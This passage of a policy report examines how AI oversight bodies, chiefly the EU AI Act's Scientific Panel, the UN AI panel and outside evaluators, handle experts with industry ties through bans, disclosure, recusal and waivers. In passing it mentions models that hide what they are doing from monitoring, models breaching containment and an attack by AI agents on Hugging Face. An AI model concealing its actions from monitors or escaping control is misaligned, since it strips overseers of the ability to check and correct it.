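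The coin experiments also differ from expert panels in ways that probably matter. The students were strangers with no reputation to protect, and the estimators couldn't check the advice, whereas panel members know one another's work and can read the evidence. But experts may not use disclosures much either. In a randomised trial published in 2019, Leslie John and colleagues showed some peer reviewers at an emergency medicine journal the authors' conflict statements and withheld them from others. Across nearly 1,500 manuscripts, the two groups gave almost identical ratings. The reviewers may have decided, correctly, that the conflicts didn't affect the quality of the work, but an editor couldn't have relied on them to correct for bias. An earlier study that Boyd and Bero cite found that readers rated research with declared competing interests as less believable, so the effect seems to depend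 on who is reading and what they have to judge.

Disclosure is also less useful when nearly everyone has ties. If 10 of 12 members disclose a tie, the audience learns little about whose advice to discount. It would learn more from the amount and kind of each tie, particularly whether a member has ties only to the developer under review.

### The persuasive expert without a vote

The main objection to all these roles is that an expert may influence the outcome as much by speaking as by voting. Suppose one member of a 12-member panel has a tie that makes her 10 percentage points more likely to favour the developer, roughly Pham-Kanter's estimate for FDA advisers tied only to the sponsor. If she votes, her bias adds an average of 0.1 votes for the developer. If she only speaks, but her arguments make each of the other 11 members one percentage point more likely to agree with her, she adds 0.11.

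Labour-side critics of IARC made a similar complaint about its observers, who don't vote either. Hazards, a workplace-safety campaign magazine, quoted a count that classed 69% of observers at IARC meetings as aligned with industry and 12% with public health. It said they had "considerable influence" because they took full part in the discussions. The magazine isn't neutral, and a count of affiliations doesn't prove influence. IARC says observers may now speak only when the chair explicitly invites them, usually after the scientists have discussed the data.

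Interested organisations seem to value seats without a vote. Cogliano lists cases where they sent staff to Lyon to monitor an IARC meeting through an observer or invited specialist. He also quotes a letter from someone the US Environmental Protection Agency had invited to a conference it was planning on people's exposure to pollutants. The writer described the conference as an opportunity to present a client's position that people near a polluted site ate 1 to 3 grams of fish a day, when the agency assumed 30. The proposed work included a task costing about $15,000.

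A regulator can take a conflicted expert's evidence in writing. Other panel members can then check each claim, and the record shows exactly what she told them. Her manner and seniority count for less on paper. But she can't see where the panel has misunderstood her, so the process needs at least one round of written questions and answers.

The expert can also answer questions in person and leave before the panel deliberates. Some experimental evidence supports having her leave. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in 2013 that people who learned of an adviser's conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would seem to accuse the adviser of dishonesty or deny her a benefit. The pressure eased when they could decide in private, when they could change their minds later, or when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict. A chair could create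 all three conditions by announcing the conflict herself, sending the expert out, and letting members revise a provisional vote the next day. The participants were ordinary people making personal choices, so scientists on a panel might feel less pressure, though colleagues who expect to meet again could feel more.

Leaving doesn't undo what the expert has already told the panel, so the panel needs someone without her tie to answer her. In 2011 experiments by Cain and colleagues, people corrected better for biased advice when they saw it alongside unbiased advice. On the AI panel, the statistician could challenge the engineer's claim that a low failure rate proves the model safe. He could not easily challenge her claim that the developer's monitoring would catch a model that hid what it was doing, because he has never seen such monitoring at work. An expert from a rival developer might be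 able to, and Cogliano lists balancing opposed interests as one approach that organisations use. Balancing works only if the experts' interests are opposed, which they may not be when the panel is setting a testing standard for every developer.

A rebuttal also can't expose a fact that only the tied expert knows and chooses not to mention. The panel would be more likely to find such a fact if it required the developer to hand over its test logs and asked the engineer to explain them in front of someone who had already read them.

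## How do today's AI oversight bodies treat experts with industry ties?

Since June 2026, the European Union has had a standing panel much like the one imagined in earlier sections. The Scientific Panel advises national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act on developers of general-purpose models. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June for two-year terms (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

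The panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office that a model may pose a risk across the EU. More than half of the members must support an alert before the panel can send it. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to close the alert or act on it, for instance by demanding documents or having the model tested. Like an FDA advisory committee, the panel can't bind the body it advises, but it can raise a danger without being asked.

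### A ban on jobs and contracts

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires that a member be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship with" a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models during the two-year term, but adds the qualification "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity".

The qualification may simply explain why the EU bans such jobs and contracts, in which case the ban covers all of them, or it may limit the ban to contracts that could sway a member. The first reading would be absurd, because it would bar anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription, which is a contract with a provider. Under the second, someone must judge which contracts could sway a member. That would presumably be the Commission, since its AI Office can take measures against a member who breaks the rule, but the regulation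 doesn't require the Commission to give reasons.

The rule was stricter for applicants. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) excluded any employee or contractor of a provider from the day they applied, without the qualification. Applications closed on 14 September 2025, eight and a half months before the Commission announced the panel, so an engineer at a developer would have had to resign before she knew whether she had a seat. Serving on the panel would not have replaced her salary either, because the Commission pays members only when it appoints them to work on tasks the AI Office has requested. It does not pay them for alerts they prepare on their own initiative.

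The word "provider" also covers more than the few companies that build frontier models. Under the AI Act, it means anyone who develops an AI system and puts it on the market under their own name, including public bodies. Read literally, the ban could exclude a professor whose university had released a language model, though the qualification probably keeps her eligible.

The ban does not mention shares, so an engineer who leaves a developer satisfies it immediately, even if most of her savings are still in that company's stock. US law, by contrast, would bar her from advising on the company's model without a waiver.

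### How the rule narrowed

The Commission had first proposed much stricter rules. It published a draft on 18 October 2024 and took comments until 15 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on European Commission draft implementing regulation*. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights organisation, quoted the draft in its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024). The draft barred experts from having "financial or other interests" in a provider and required the Commission to select them for, among other things, "absence of conflict of interest".

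ICCL noticed that the draft contradicted itself. It required panel members to have no conflicts, but its preamble told the panel's organisers to consider possible conflicts when they assigned members to tasks. ICCL wanted the Commission to drop the passage about tasks and state that a declared conflict made an applicant ineligible. In March 2025 the Commission instead removed the requirement that members have no conflicts and kept the instruction to consider conflicts task by task.

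LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025), a legal news summary, notes that the final text doesn't expressly treat work for think tanks, copyright holders or organisations outside the AI market as compromising an expert's independence. So a member could advise a publisher that is suing a developer, or work at a think tank that a developer funds, and still meet the independence condition. The member would have to declare the work if it could reasonably make them seem biased.

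The draft would have been hard to apply. Many people hold pension or index funds that include Microsoft, Alphabet or Nvidia, which gives them a financial interest in an AI provider. US rules exempt such holdings, but the draft language that ICCL quoted did not. The words "or other interests" might also have excluded researchers who depend on a developer for access to its models. The Commission could have fixed these problems by setting a limit on the value of shares. Instead, it removed shares from the membership condition altogether, which allowed much larger conflicts of interest than those created by fund holdings.

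### The argument over strict exclusion

Before the draft appeared, ICCL argued for a conflict-free panel in a letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024). ICCL argued that AI companies have paid for think tanks and academic research for years to influence regulators indirectly, and that no official could manage conflicts in that environment. The letter quotes David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, who wrote that a conflict of interest "cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." ICCL also warned that developers will challenge decisions that rest on the panel's advice, as the maker of Hopveus did when it got a refusal overturned because one adviser had led work on a rival product.

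The legal argument is stronger than the claim about supply, because that ruling did not depend on proof of bias. ICCL quotes a US antitrust official who said truly neutral academic experts were becoming rare in many fields, then assures the Commission that it "will not find it difficult" to build an excellent and impartial panel. Both can be true if the Commission needs only 60 people and has no preference about which ones. In a footnote, ICCL says that if the Commission can't find enough experts without conflicts, it should consider those with conflicts for the Advisory Forum, a separate body, and keep them off the panel.

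*Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, an opinion piece in Tech Policy Press, argues that the best minds in AI often have ties to industry through research grants, policy work, or contracts to attack models in search of weaknesses. It says this "need not be a problem" if a decent number of the scientific panel's members have no such ties and the panel is impartial as a group. It also calls for members in their 20s and 30s who work on frontier AI, and warns against "a panel of retirees".

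Judging the group instead of each member suits a panel of 60 better than a panel of five. If six members lean towards a developer, the other 54 can outvote them. But smaller teams do most of the panel's work. For each task, the Commission may appoint one lead member, called a rapporteur, and two contributors. One conflicted person would then be a third of the team.

Applications to the EU's AI panel are good evidence that a regulator can fill a large panel while barring members from having a job or contract with a provider. Over 1,000 experts applied for the 60 seats, according to a spokesman for a Czech university with two members on the panel, cited in Metro.cz's *Dva univerzitní odborníci z Ostravy budou v panelu EU pro umělou inteligenci*. That is at least 16 applicants per seat, and the call had told all of them about the rule. The total doesn't show how many applicants had the scarcest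 knowledge, which is how developers train and monitor their models. The call asked for expertise in at least one of eight areas, ranging from cyber offence to measuring computing power, so a candidate could qualify without that knowledge.

Nationality requirements may have restricted the European Commission's choice of panel members as much as independence requirements did. At least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, which leaves at most 12 seats for everyone else. The Commission's list gives 11 members other nationalities, and four of those are from the United States or the United Kingdom, where much of the frontier industry is. Nationality doesn't show where people work, and some of the European members may work in those two countries too. *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers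 from advanced technology, describes expertise on AI risks as scarce worldwide and presents the open seats as a way to reach it.

### What members have to declare

Every applicant had to complete a declaration of interests, and the Commission would reject incomplete ones. The form defines a conflict of interest as an interest that may compromise, or that people may reasonably perceive to compromise, someone's ability to advise independently and in the public interest. This definition covers both actual and apparent conflicts, which US law handles through separate procedures.

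The form covers the past five years for most ties:

- jobs, consulting, unpaid posts and legal representation for any organisation with an interest in the panel's field
- a part in such an organisation's decisions, or a vote on its scientific advisory body
- research support to the applicant or to the institution where she works, including "non-monetary support"

The form also asks about current investments above a set size. Free computing credits seem to count as non-monetary support, and perhaps free access to models does too, which makes the form better suited to AI than one that asks only about money. Its five-year period is much longer than the 12 months for which FDA advisers report past speaking and writing fees.

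The EU form still has gaps. It asks about current investments and past support, whereas the FDA's form also covers jobs and contracts under negotiation. An EU member who is discussing a job with a developer might have to report it under the regulation's general duty to declare anything that could make her look partial, but none of the form's questions on past ties clearly prompts her to. The form would cover a grant from a foundation with an interest in the field, but not the foundation's own investments in AI companies.

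The table applies the ban and the form to the five candidates from the start of the report.

| Candidate | Does the ban on jobs and contracts exclude them? | Does the form cover the tie? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who left the developer last year and holds its shares | No | Yes, the job and, above the set size, the shares |
| Professor with a grant from a rival developer | Only if the grant counts as her own contract | Yes |
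| Head of a non-profit that tests the developer's models under contract | Unclear, because the contract belongs to the non-profit | Yes |
| Woman whose brother is a manager at the developer | No | No, since close family means spouse, children and parents |
| Statistician with no ties | No | There is nothing to declare |

The engineer has the most money at stake but passes easily, while it is unclear whether the two people with ties through an institution would pass. The statistician might still not get a seat, because the call required a record of scientific impact on AI research or on the study of AI's effects, and he has never worked with a large model.

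### Does the EU panel have a waiver?

The regulation has no waiver clause, so no official can let a developer's employee serve even if the panel needs her. This makes the rule stricter than the American one for jobs and contracts.

The EU regulation is looser about every other tie, because none automatically disqualifies a member and so no waiver is needed. When the Commission picks people for a task, it consults the panel's chair and considers expertise, availability, security concerns and possible conflicts together. If a member owns shares in the developer under review, the Commission might choose a colleague instead or decide that it needs her. This is similar to the weighing that US officials do for a committee adviser, but the regulation doesn't require a finding, written reasons or public notice. An EU panel member can therefore take part unless the Commission excludes her, while an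 FDA adviser with a disqualifying interest needs an official's permission.

One provision covers panel members who might judge their own work. If the Commission appoints a member to evaluate a model on its behalf, and that could affect her impartiality on a task she already has from the panel, the Commission must reassign the task to another member.

The EU does better at publishing the ties themselves. The panel's secretariat, which the AI Office shares with the Commission's research centre, must post each member's CV and declaration, and the European Commission offers them as a single download. The public can therefore learn, for example, that a member received a developer's grant, but not how officials weighed it. The FDA publishes how officials weighed the ties they waived but discloses little about other ties. The Future of Life Institute had asked for a two-week deadline for posting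 declarations, but the final text requires the secretariat to post them "without undue delay".

The regulation leaves recusal from votes to the panel's own rules of procedure. An alert needs the support of a majority of the panel's 60 members, or 31, however many of them vote. If 15 members with ties to a developer stood aside, an alert about that developer would need 31 votes from the remaining 45, or 69% of them. Under this wording, recusal has the same effect as a vote against the alert, which benefits the developer. Requests for a developer's documents similarly need the support of a third of all members, or 20 people. The Commission could avoid this effect by counting only members without conflicts, but that would require amending the regulation.

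A reserve list weakens the claim that a conflicted member is irreplaceable. Applicants who met the criteria but didn't get a seat go on the list for the panel's two-year term, and the Commission can use it to replace a member it dismisses. With over 1,000 applicants, the list could be long, and the Commission would struggle to argue that nobody else was available unless it had gone through the list. The Future of Life Institute objected that a reserve list goes out of date quickly in this field and that a new call would reach people who had been too busy the first time. The final text allows a new call "where necessary". The regulation provides for replacing dismissed members and reassigning tasks, but not for bringing in a reservist for one meeting, as the FDA does with temporary members.

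### The panel's first test

The conflict rules came under pressure within months. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models, and on whether people can still monitor what models do. The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked both companies for every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result. The second regular meeting, on 23 November, was the panel's first in person, and members discussed the scope of their early work on cyber risks, loss of control and other dangers.

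The panel's early business, such as choosing a chair, raised few conflicts. But its questions to two named companies are, in American terms, a matter involving specific parties, where a member's ties to either company or a rival matter most. In its announcement, the Commission didn't name the members who wrote the questions or mention whether any recused themselves.

A developer could try to use an expert's undisclosed or mishandled tie to challenge regulatory action in court, as ICCL had warned. A request for information is a weak target because it decides nothing about the developer's product. If a qualified alert led to a restriction on the developer's model, that restriction would be a much better target.

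The panel's membership also illustrates the case for allowing former employees. Miles Brundage, one of its two American members, led policy research at OpenAI and left in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. That job ended nearly a year before applications closed, so the ban on current employment doesn't apply to it, though the form's five-year question covers it. A member like Brundage knows how a developer handles its own safety promises, which few academics can learn from outside. The regulation leaves it to the Commission and the chair to decide matters such as whether he should work on questions addressed to his former employer.

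### Where the EU lets industry in

The EU keeps developers off the panel, but companies, including small ones and startups, have seats on the Advisory Forum beside academics and civil society groups. The forum, which the Commission appointed on the same day as the panel, advises on the AI Act more broadly, including technical standards. ICCL's fallback for conflicted experts therefore exists, although the forum does not handle alerts about particular models.

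The panel can also hear from people it could not admit as members. If at least three members ask, the chair can have the secretariat organise a hearing with outsiders to gather evidence for an opinion or an alert. The secretariat must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded. A developer's engineer could explain a training method there without joining the panel. This is similar to the European Medicines Agency's expert witness role, with the advantage that the public learns who spoke.

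Rules for one body don't bind people who influence the Commission in other ways. In June 2026, four campaign groups called on the Commission to revoke the appointment of its new AI envoy, Jim Hagemann Snabe, because he chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which has large stakes in the AI market (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *civil society groups call on Commission to revoke AI envoy appointment*, Transparency International EU). He had suspended his membership of advisory boards at Google Cloud and C3.ai, an AI software company. In November, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said he was focusing on five industrial sectors, with first results due in two weeks (*EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*, The Brussels Times).

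A company chairman may be well placed to serve as an envoy who promotes AI in industry, which is a different job from serving on a panel that warns about dangerous models. But a seat on the panel would have required him to show independence from every AI provider. The campaigners' complaint also shows a limit of suspending an advisory post as a remedy, because the person can expect to return to the post and perhaps be paid for it again.

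### The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. Secretary-General António Guterres drew up a shortlist, and the General Assembly appointed the panel. At their first meeting, Guterres told the members that they belonged to a "global, independent scientific body", according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. The panel's job is to assess the evidence on AI for governments, not to enforce rules against developers.

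When the UN Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report in July 2026, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden examined the panel's independence. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) found that the report names the panel's funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions. The report also doesn't separate money from in-kind support or include declarations of individual members' interests. The researchers add that none of this is evidence that anyone has captured the panel.

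The EU published its members' declarations, while the UN report only named its donors. Declarations would matter especially for the UN panel because Nafeez Ahmed had reported links between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Without declarations, outsiders have to rely on journalists to find such links, and journalists look hardest at famous members. The IPCC doesn't publish its authors' forms either, but it publishes the exceptions it grants. Tucker and colleagues found that neither the UN report nor the documents on how the panel works explain how the panel secures its independence from industry.

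Some observers were as concerned about government influence on the UN's AI panel as about industry ties. States choose the members and receive the reports, which the UN schedules to inform its diplomatic meetings on AI. These observers compare the panel to the IPCC, where governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. A conflict-of-interest form would not reveal this pressure, because a scientist may depend on her government for a salary, a visa or a research budget without having any stake in an AI company.

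Tucker and colleagues also criticise the UN panel's evidence. The panel warns in its report that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet its claims about what AI can do rely heavily on figures from developers and groups close to them. This weakness would remain even if none of the 40 members had industry ties. The panel can fix it only by finding other evidence or explaining how it corrected for the source of the figures.

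In September, the panel published its first thematic brief, on the attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out on the online platform Hugging Face. The brief concluded that the incident gave no assurance that people could reliably keep AI agents under control, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Guterres welcomed the brief and encouraged experts from frontier developers to engage further. It has no legal effect, but it can influence governments with power over OpenAI. The panel began with general assessments but, like the EU panel, has now judged a named developer.

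The third body is older and less formal. After a summit in November 2023, the UK government asked Yoshua Bengio, a prize-winning Canadian AI researcher, to chair an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. An expert panel advises Bengio. Countries nominate its members, so the people most likely to be excluded are those a government does not want to send. The list in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* includes professors, but also officials such as France's national coordinator for AI and an adviser at the European AI Office.

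Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have commented on the report as reviewers. They can correct errors about their own systems without having a say in the conclusions, but a company that knows more than the writers can also use its corrections to influence what they write.

Bengio chairs the report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. These roles create no financial conflict, and each body has good reason to include him. But because the bodies' memberships overlap, the same warning from all three is weaker evidence for a government than it would be from three separate groups. When few experts lack industry ties, bodies that admit only those experts will tend to share members.

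### Evaluators whom developers choose

Even a panel with no ties to developers depends on test results, many of which come from outside evaluators who work with developers. The AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models give such evaluators a role in assessing the most serious risks. In June 2026 the AI Office invited organisations to discuss how independent these evaluators should have to be, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) also covered their qualifications. Experts from 19 organisations attended the online workshop on 15 July. In October the Commission published its account of the workshop in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

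The AI Office wants evaluators to be free from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". It proposed scoring each evaluator on qualifications and independence, and participants suggested clearer criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office says its views may change, so these are not yet binding requirements.

A score suits this field better than a ban, because an evaluator that charges a developer for its work is never entirely free of financial influence. But the result depends on how the AI Office combines skill and independence. Suppose one evaluator scores 9 out of 10 for skill and 3 for independence, and another scores 6 for both. If the AI Office adds the scores, the two are equal at 12. If it sets a minimum of 5 on each scale, only the second qualifies. Adding the scores works like an automatic waiver, because great skill makes up for a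 serious tie without anyone having to sign off. A minimum works like a recusal rule and could leave too few evaluators who know how to test a frontier model.

The organisations at the workshop had a stake in this choice. The AI Office picked participants partly for their experience in evaluating general-purpose models, so some of them would presumably be scored under the criteria they were helping to improve. They were also the most likely to know where a criterion would fail in practice. The AI Office made the decision itself and published a written report on the points they raised, which is a reasonable way to use advice from participants with conflicts of interest.

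OpenAI's November arrangement with its four outside assessors would be hard to score under such a system. A developer that can approve members of an evaluator's team, as OpenAI reportedly often can, appears to have operational influence over the evaluation, even if it never interferes with the findings. A high score for financial independence would not remove that influence, so the AI Office would need to score each kind of influence separately.

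Some groups want to build a profession of AI auditors who answer to someone other than the developer. Brundage founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that campaigns for independent safety audits of frontier models. Kahn (2026) reported its launch in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. Brundage objects that developers currently set their own norms for safety testing. According to The Decoder, business customers and insurers could push developers to accept audits by insisting on them, even without a legal requirement.

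Who pays would then depend on who demands the audit. A developer that needs a certificate to win customers will look for the cheapest or friendliest auditor those customers accept. An insurer that will have to pay for an accident wants an auditor who finds faults, and could choose one itself. The insurer has a financial interest too, but that interest favors strict audits, at least until the insurer worries about losing the developer's business to a competitor.

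The problem of donors comes up again with AVERI's own funding. AVERI has raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies. Brundage told reporters that these employees "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. Although funding a group that wants stricter scrutiny of their employers is hardly in those companies' interest, the donors may own company shares, and a donor can want tough audits for the whole industry while hoping that her own company does well in them. AVERI could reduce the doubt by publishing the size of these gifts and the donors' employers. Publishing full names might deter employees who fear their employer's reaction.

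## How should an AI oversight body choose between recusal and a waiver?

The EU keeps developers' employees off its scientific panel and lets the Commission judge nearly every other tie. A body that wanted a clearer policy could exclude everyone with a tie and pay to train people who have none. It could exclude people with ties by default and grant waivers to those it needs. Or it could let experts with ties explain the evidence and leave the vote to members without ties. Each of these policies has defenders in the debate over AI regulation, though some defend only part of it.

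### Exclude strictly and pay for an independent pool

ICCL took the strict position in its letter about the EU panel. Strict exclusion protects decisions from challenges in court and keeps up the pressure to train independent experts, because a regulator that can always sign a waiver for a developer's former engineer has little reason to ask for money to train its own experts.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, apply a similar principle to money. Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at the federal standards institute. They want "no dollar generated by an AI company" to influence the standards that govern AI companies. They compare developers who pay their own evaluators to the securities issuers who paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, an arrangement that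 damaged public trust. They also want conflict-of-interest rules that make evaluation a career in itself, rather than a step toward a job at a developer.

The weakness of this position is that a regulator that has to judge a model this year can't use people who will finish their training in 2031. Von Knebel writes in *Bridging the Expertise Gap* that regulators struggle to recruit specialists because companies pay more, and that only people close to frontier development may be able to anticipate some new risks. If that is right, a body that excluded everyone with industry ties today would be slow to notice some of those risks.

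### Grant waivers case by case

The best argument for waivers is that ties vary widely in size. One expert may have earned $2,000 for a talk at a developer, while another has her life savings in its shares, and a blanket recusal rule would treat them alike.

In AI, the closest thing to a defence of this position is the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The signatories do not want a developer to own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on its findings. For conflicts that remain, they ask evaluators to "disclose and mitigate". They also want each developer to bring in several evaluation organisations and let them report where they disagree, which would make one evaluator's bias easier to spot.

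The letter concerns private evaluators, not members of a government panel, and the Forum's members would lose work if governments adopted a strict rule. The harder problem is who judges whether an expert has mitigated a conflict enough. The waiver figures GAO collected vary so widely between FDA committees that officials' discretion probably explains part of the difference. In a field where most candidates have ties, officials might sign waivers so often that nobody would read them.

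### Let tied experts speak and others vote

Bak-Coleman explains that when the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write medical guidelines, they let a panellist with a tie to the maker of a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations that tie affects. The panel keeps her knowledge, and outsiders have less reason to doubt the vote.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar arrangement for AI in July 2026. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* describes a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private watchdog that US brokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. According to SiliconANGLE, he wants the private sector to provide most of the infrastructure and technical talent, and a board of independent experts and open-source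 representatives to lead the work.

The board might not be wholly independent, though. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes a "majority-independent" board, and Fortune (2026) presumes that AI companies would have representatives on it. If an 11-seat board had six independent members and five from industry, the industry members would need to persuade only one of the six to form a majority. Nguyen and colleagues point out that FINRA also requires public governors to outnumber industry ones. Critics still worry that the public members' own interests can shift and pull the board away from the public's priorities. Engineers on loan from developers could also influence test results before the board saw them, by deciding how hard to push a model.

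Letting only members without industry ties vote can also leave very few voters. If eight of 11 members have ties, three people decide, and two make a majority. Those two may understand the evidence least. In the earlier calculation with five votes, specialists with a moderate bias improved a panel of unbiased generalists.

These weaknesses suggest combining the approaches. The best default is to let experts with industry ties advise but not vote, which keeps most of their knowledge and lowers the risk. Waivers make sense for voting members the body has tried and failed to replace. Funding a pool of independent experts should make those failures rarer.

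### Six questions, in order

For each expert with a tie, an official could ask:

1. Does the matter concern one developer's model or a rule for every developer?
2. What is the tie, and is it to the developer under review or to a rival?
3. Has anyone looked for a substitute, and is the search on record?
4. What is the smallest role that would give the panel what she knows?
5. If she needs a waiver, who signs it?
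6. What will the body publish before the meeting, and how will it report the vote?

The official should first identify what kind of matter the panel is handling, because ties to rival developers may balance each other when the panel judges one model but not when it writes a testing standard. Writing a standard also usually takes months, which is long enough to find a substitute for an expert with ties, so a body should rarely need a waiver for that work.

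To classify the tie, the official needs to know about the expert's recent and possible future ties as well as her current ones. The AEF-1 standard asks only about current employment, and Bak-Coleman gives examples of what this misses. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in 2026 was discussing a job there, and the team could still record "No". Another METR researcher had recently left OpenAI and worked on a report that evaluated it. These cases don't show that anyone slanted a finding, and Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own disclosures. The journal *PNAS* asks its authors about the previous 48 months. An AI body could ask about the same period and about any job the expert has discussed, however informally.

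An expert should not vote, however qualified, if they own shares in the developer, have a job offer from it, sit on its advisory board, or own enough shares in a rival to matter to them financially. Past jobs and indirect grants are better suited to an appearance authorization.

The record of the search should list whom the body approached and why each person was unsuitable. Without it, the claim that an expert is irreplaceable is only an opinion. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) gives a British example. In April 2025 the government gave notice of a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Yoshua Bengio founded. The first reason it gave was its "unique relationship" with Bengio as chair of the International AI Safety Report. The report has one chair, so this was accurate, but the relationship was unique because the government had already appointed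 him, which doesn't show that nobody else had the knowledge. A body that keeps appointing the same person will find that person harder to replace each time.

The official can find the expert's smallest useful role by starting with written answers and asking what the panel would lose by stopping there. If members need to question the expert, she can answer in person and leave. If they need her throughout the discussion, she can serve as an invited specialist does at IARC. She needs a vote only if the others couldn't weigh the evidence even after she had explained it.

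The official who wants the expert should not sign the waiver, because she has a meeting to run and therefore a reason to find the conflict tolerable. She can request the waiver in writing, and an ethics officer or a committee that doesn't report to her can decide. Whoever signs also needs to see all of the expert's posts together. Kahl describes Bengio as chairing the government's report, sitting on the advisory board of a funding programme and leading a project that the programme funds. Kahl objects that each post can be properly governed without evidence that anyone checks how they fit together.

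For each waiver, the body should publish the tie, its approximate size, the search, the reasons and the name of the person who signed before the meeting. It should do the same for appearance authorizations, which the FDA keeps private. A new body could make consent to publication a condition of appointment. The panel will also rely on outside test results, and *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), proposes that evaluators signal potential conflicts in how they produce and report results. After the meeting, the body should report the vote twice, once with all votes and once without those cast under a waiver or authorization.

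### An 11-member panel

Suppose a regulator asks 11 people whether a developer may release a new model, and eight of them have industry ties. A panel of 11 is realistic, since each of the FDA's two opioid committees has 11 core voting seats, according to GAO.

| Members | Tie | What the body does | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | They take part in full | 3 |
| 3 | To the developer: shares, an advisory board seat, a job offer | They answer questions and leave | 0 |
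| 2 | To rivals: shares, and a paid study of a competing model | They answer questions and leave | 0 |
| 1 | Works for an evaluator under contract to the developer | Grants a waiver, having found no substitute | 1 |
| 1 | Works for another evaluator under contract to the developer | Replaces her with someone from the reserve list who has no ties | 1 |
| 1 | Grant from a foundation whose founder owns shares in the developer | Grants an appearance authorization | 1 |

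Neither evaluator tested the model under review. If they had, they would be judging their own work, and the body should refuse a waiver. One specialises in cyberattacks, and a security researcher on the reserve list can do the same job. The other knows how to check whether a developer's monitoring would catch a model that hid what it was doing. The body's staff approached nine possible substitutes for her, but six also had contracts with developers, two were unavailable and one lacked the skill. The staff filed those answers, and an ethics officer signed her waiver.

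The grant holder is an easier case. The decision would not directly affect her grant, so she has no disqualifying financial interest, but an outsider who knew who funds the foundation might question her impartiality.

If six people vote 4 to 2 for release, and the evaluator and the grant holder are both in the majority, the members without ties have split 2 to 2. The body must report that split in the same announcement, because reporting only the 4 to 2 vote would overstate the independent support for release.

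The 2–2 split doesn't show that the two tied members were biased. The evaluator may have voted for release because she understood the monitoring better than anyone else. But the regulator should treat the result as unclear advice, read each member's written reasons and ask which further test might settle the disagreement. If both tied members had voted against release, the same 4–2 result would have been 4–0 without them, and the advice would look stronger. If the law makes the panel's vote binding, it should specify in advance which count decides.

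Two votes out of six can often change the outcome when the evidence is balanced. Suppose each vote is a coin toss. The four members without industry ties split 2–2 in six of 16 cases, and the two members with ties agree with each other half the time, so they break the deadlock in three of 16. The untied members split 3–1 in eight of 16 cases, and both tied members join the minority in a quarter of those, which creates a 3–3 deadlock in two of 16. The tied members therefore change the outcome in five of 16 cases, or 31%, but they can never outvote a majority of the untied members.

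Strict exclusion would leave this panel with four voters and nobody who could explain the monitoring. Letting experts with ties speak but not vote would leave the same four voters, but they could question seven experts with ties. Waivers for everyone would fill all 11 seats but give members with ties eight votes. In the EU, the Hopveus ruling might limit the body to four voters.

### What is different about AI

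A heart specialist can work for several drug companies without having ties to the maker of the drug under review or its competitors. But there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so nearly every industry tie is to the developer under review or a rival, and some organisations have ties to both. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025 and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not stop the assessment on that ground alone. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

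Because there are few developers, a body can also check everyone on its list for ties to every developer before any model arrives. Forty candidates and six developers would mean 240 checks, and officials would need to repeat one only when a candidate's circumstances changed.

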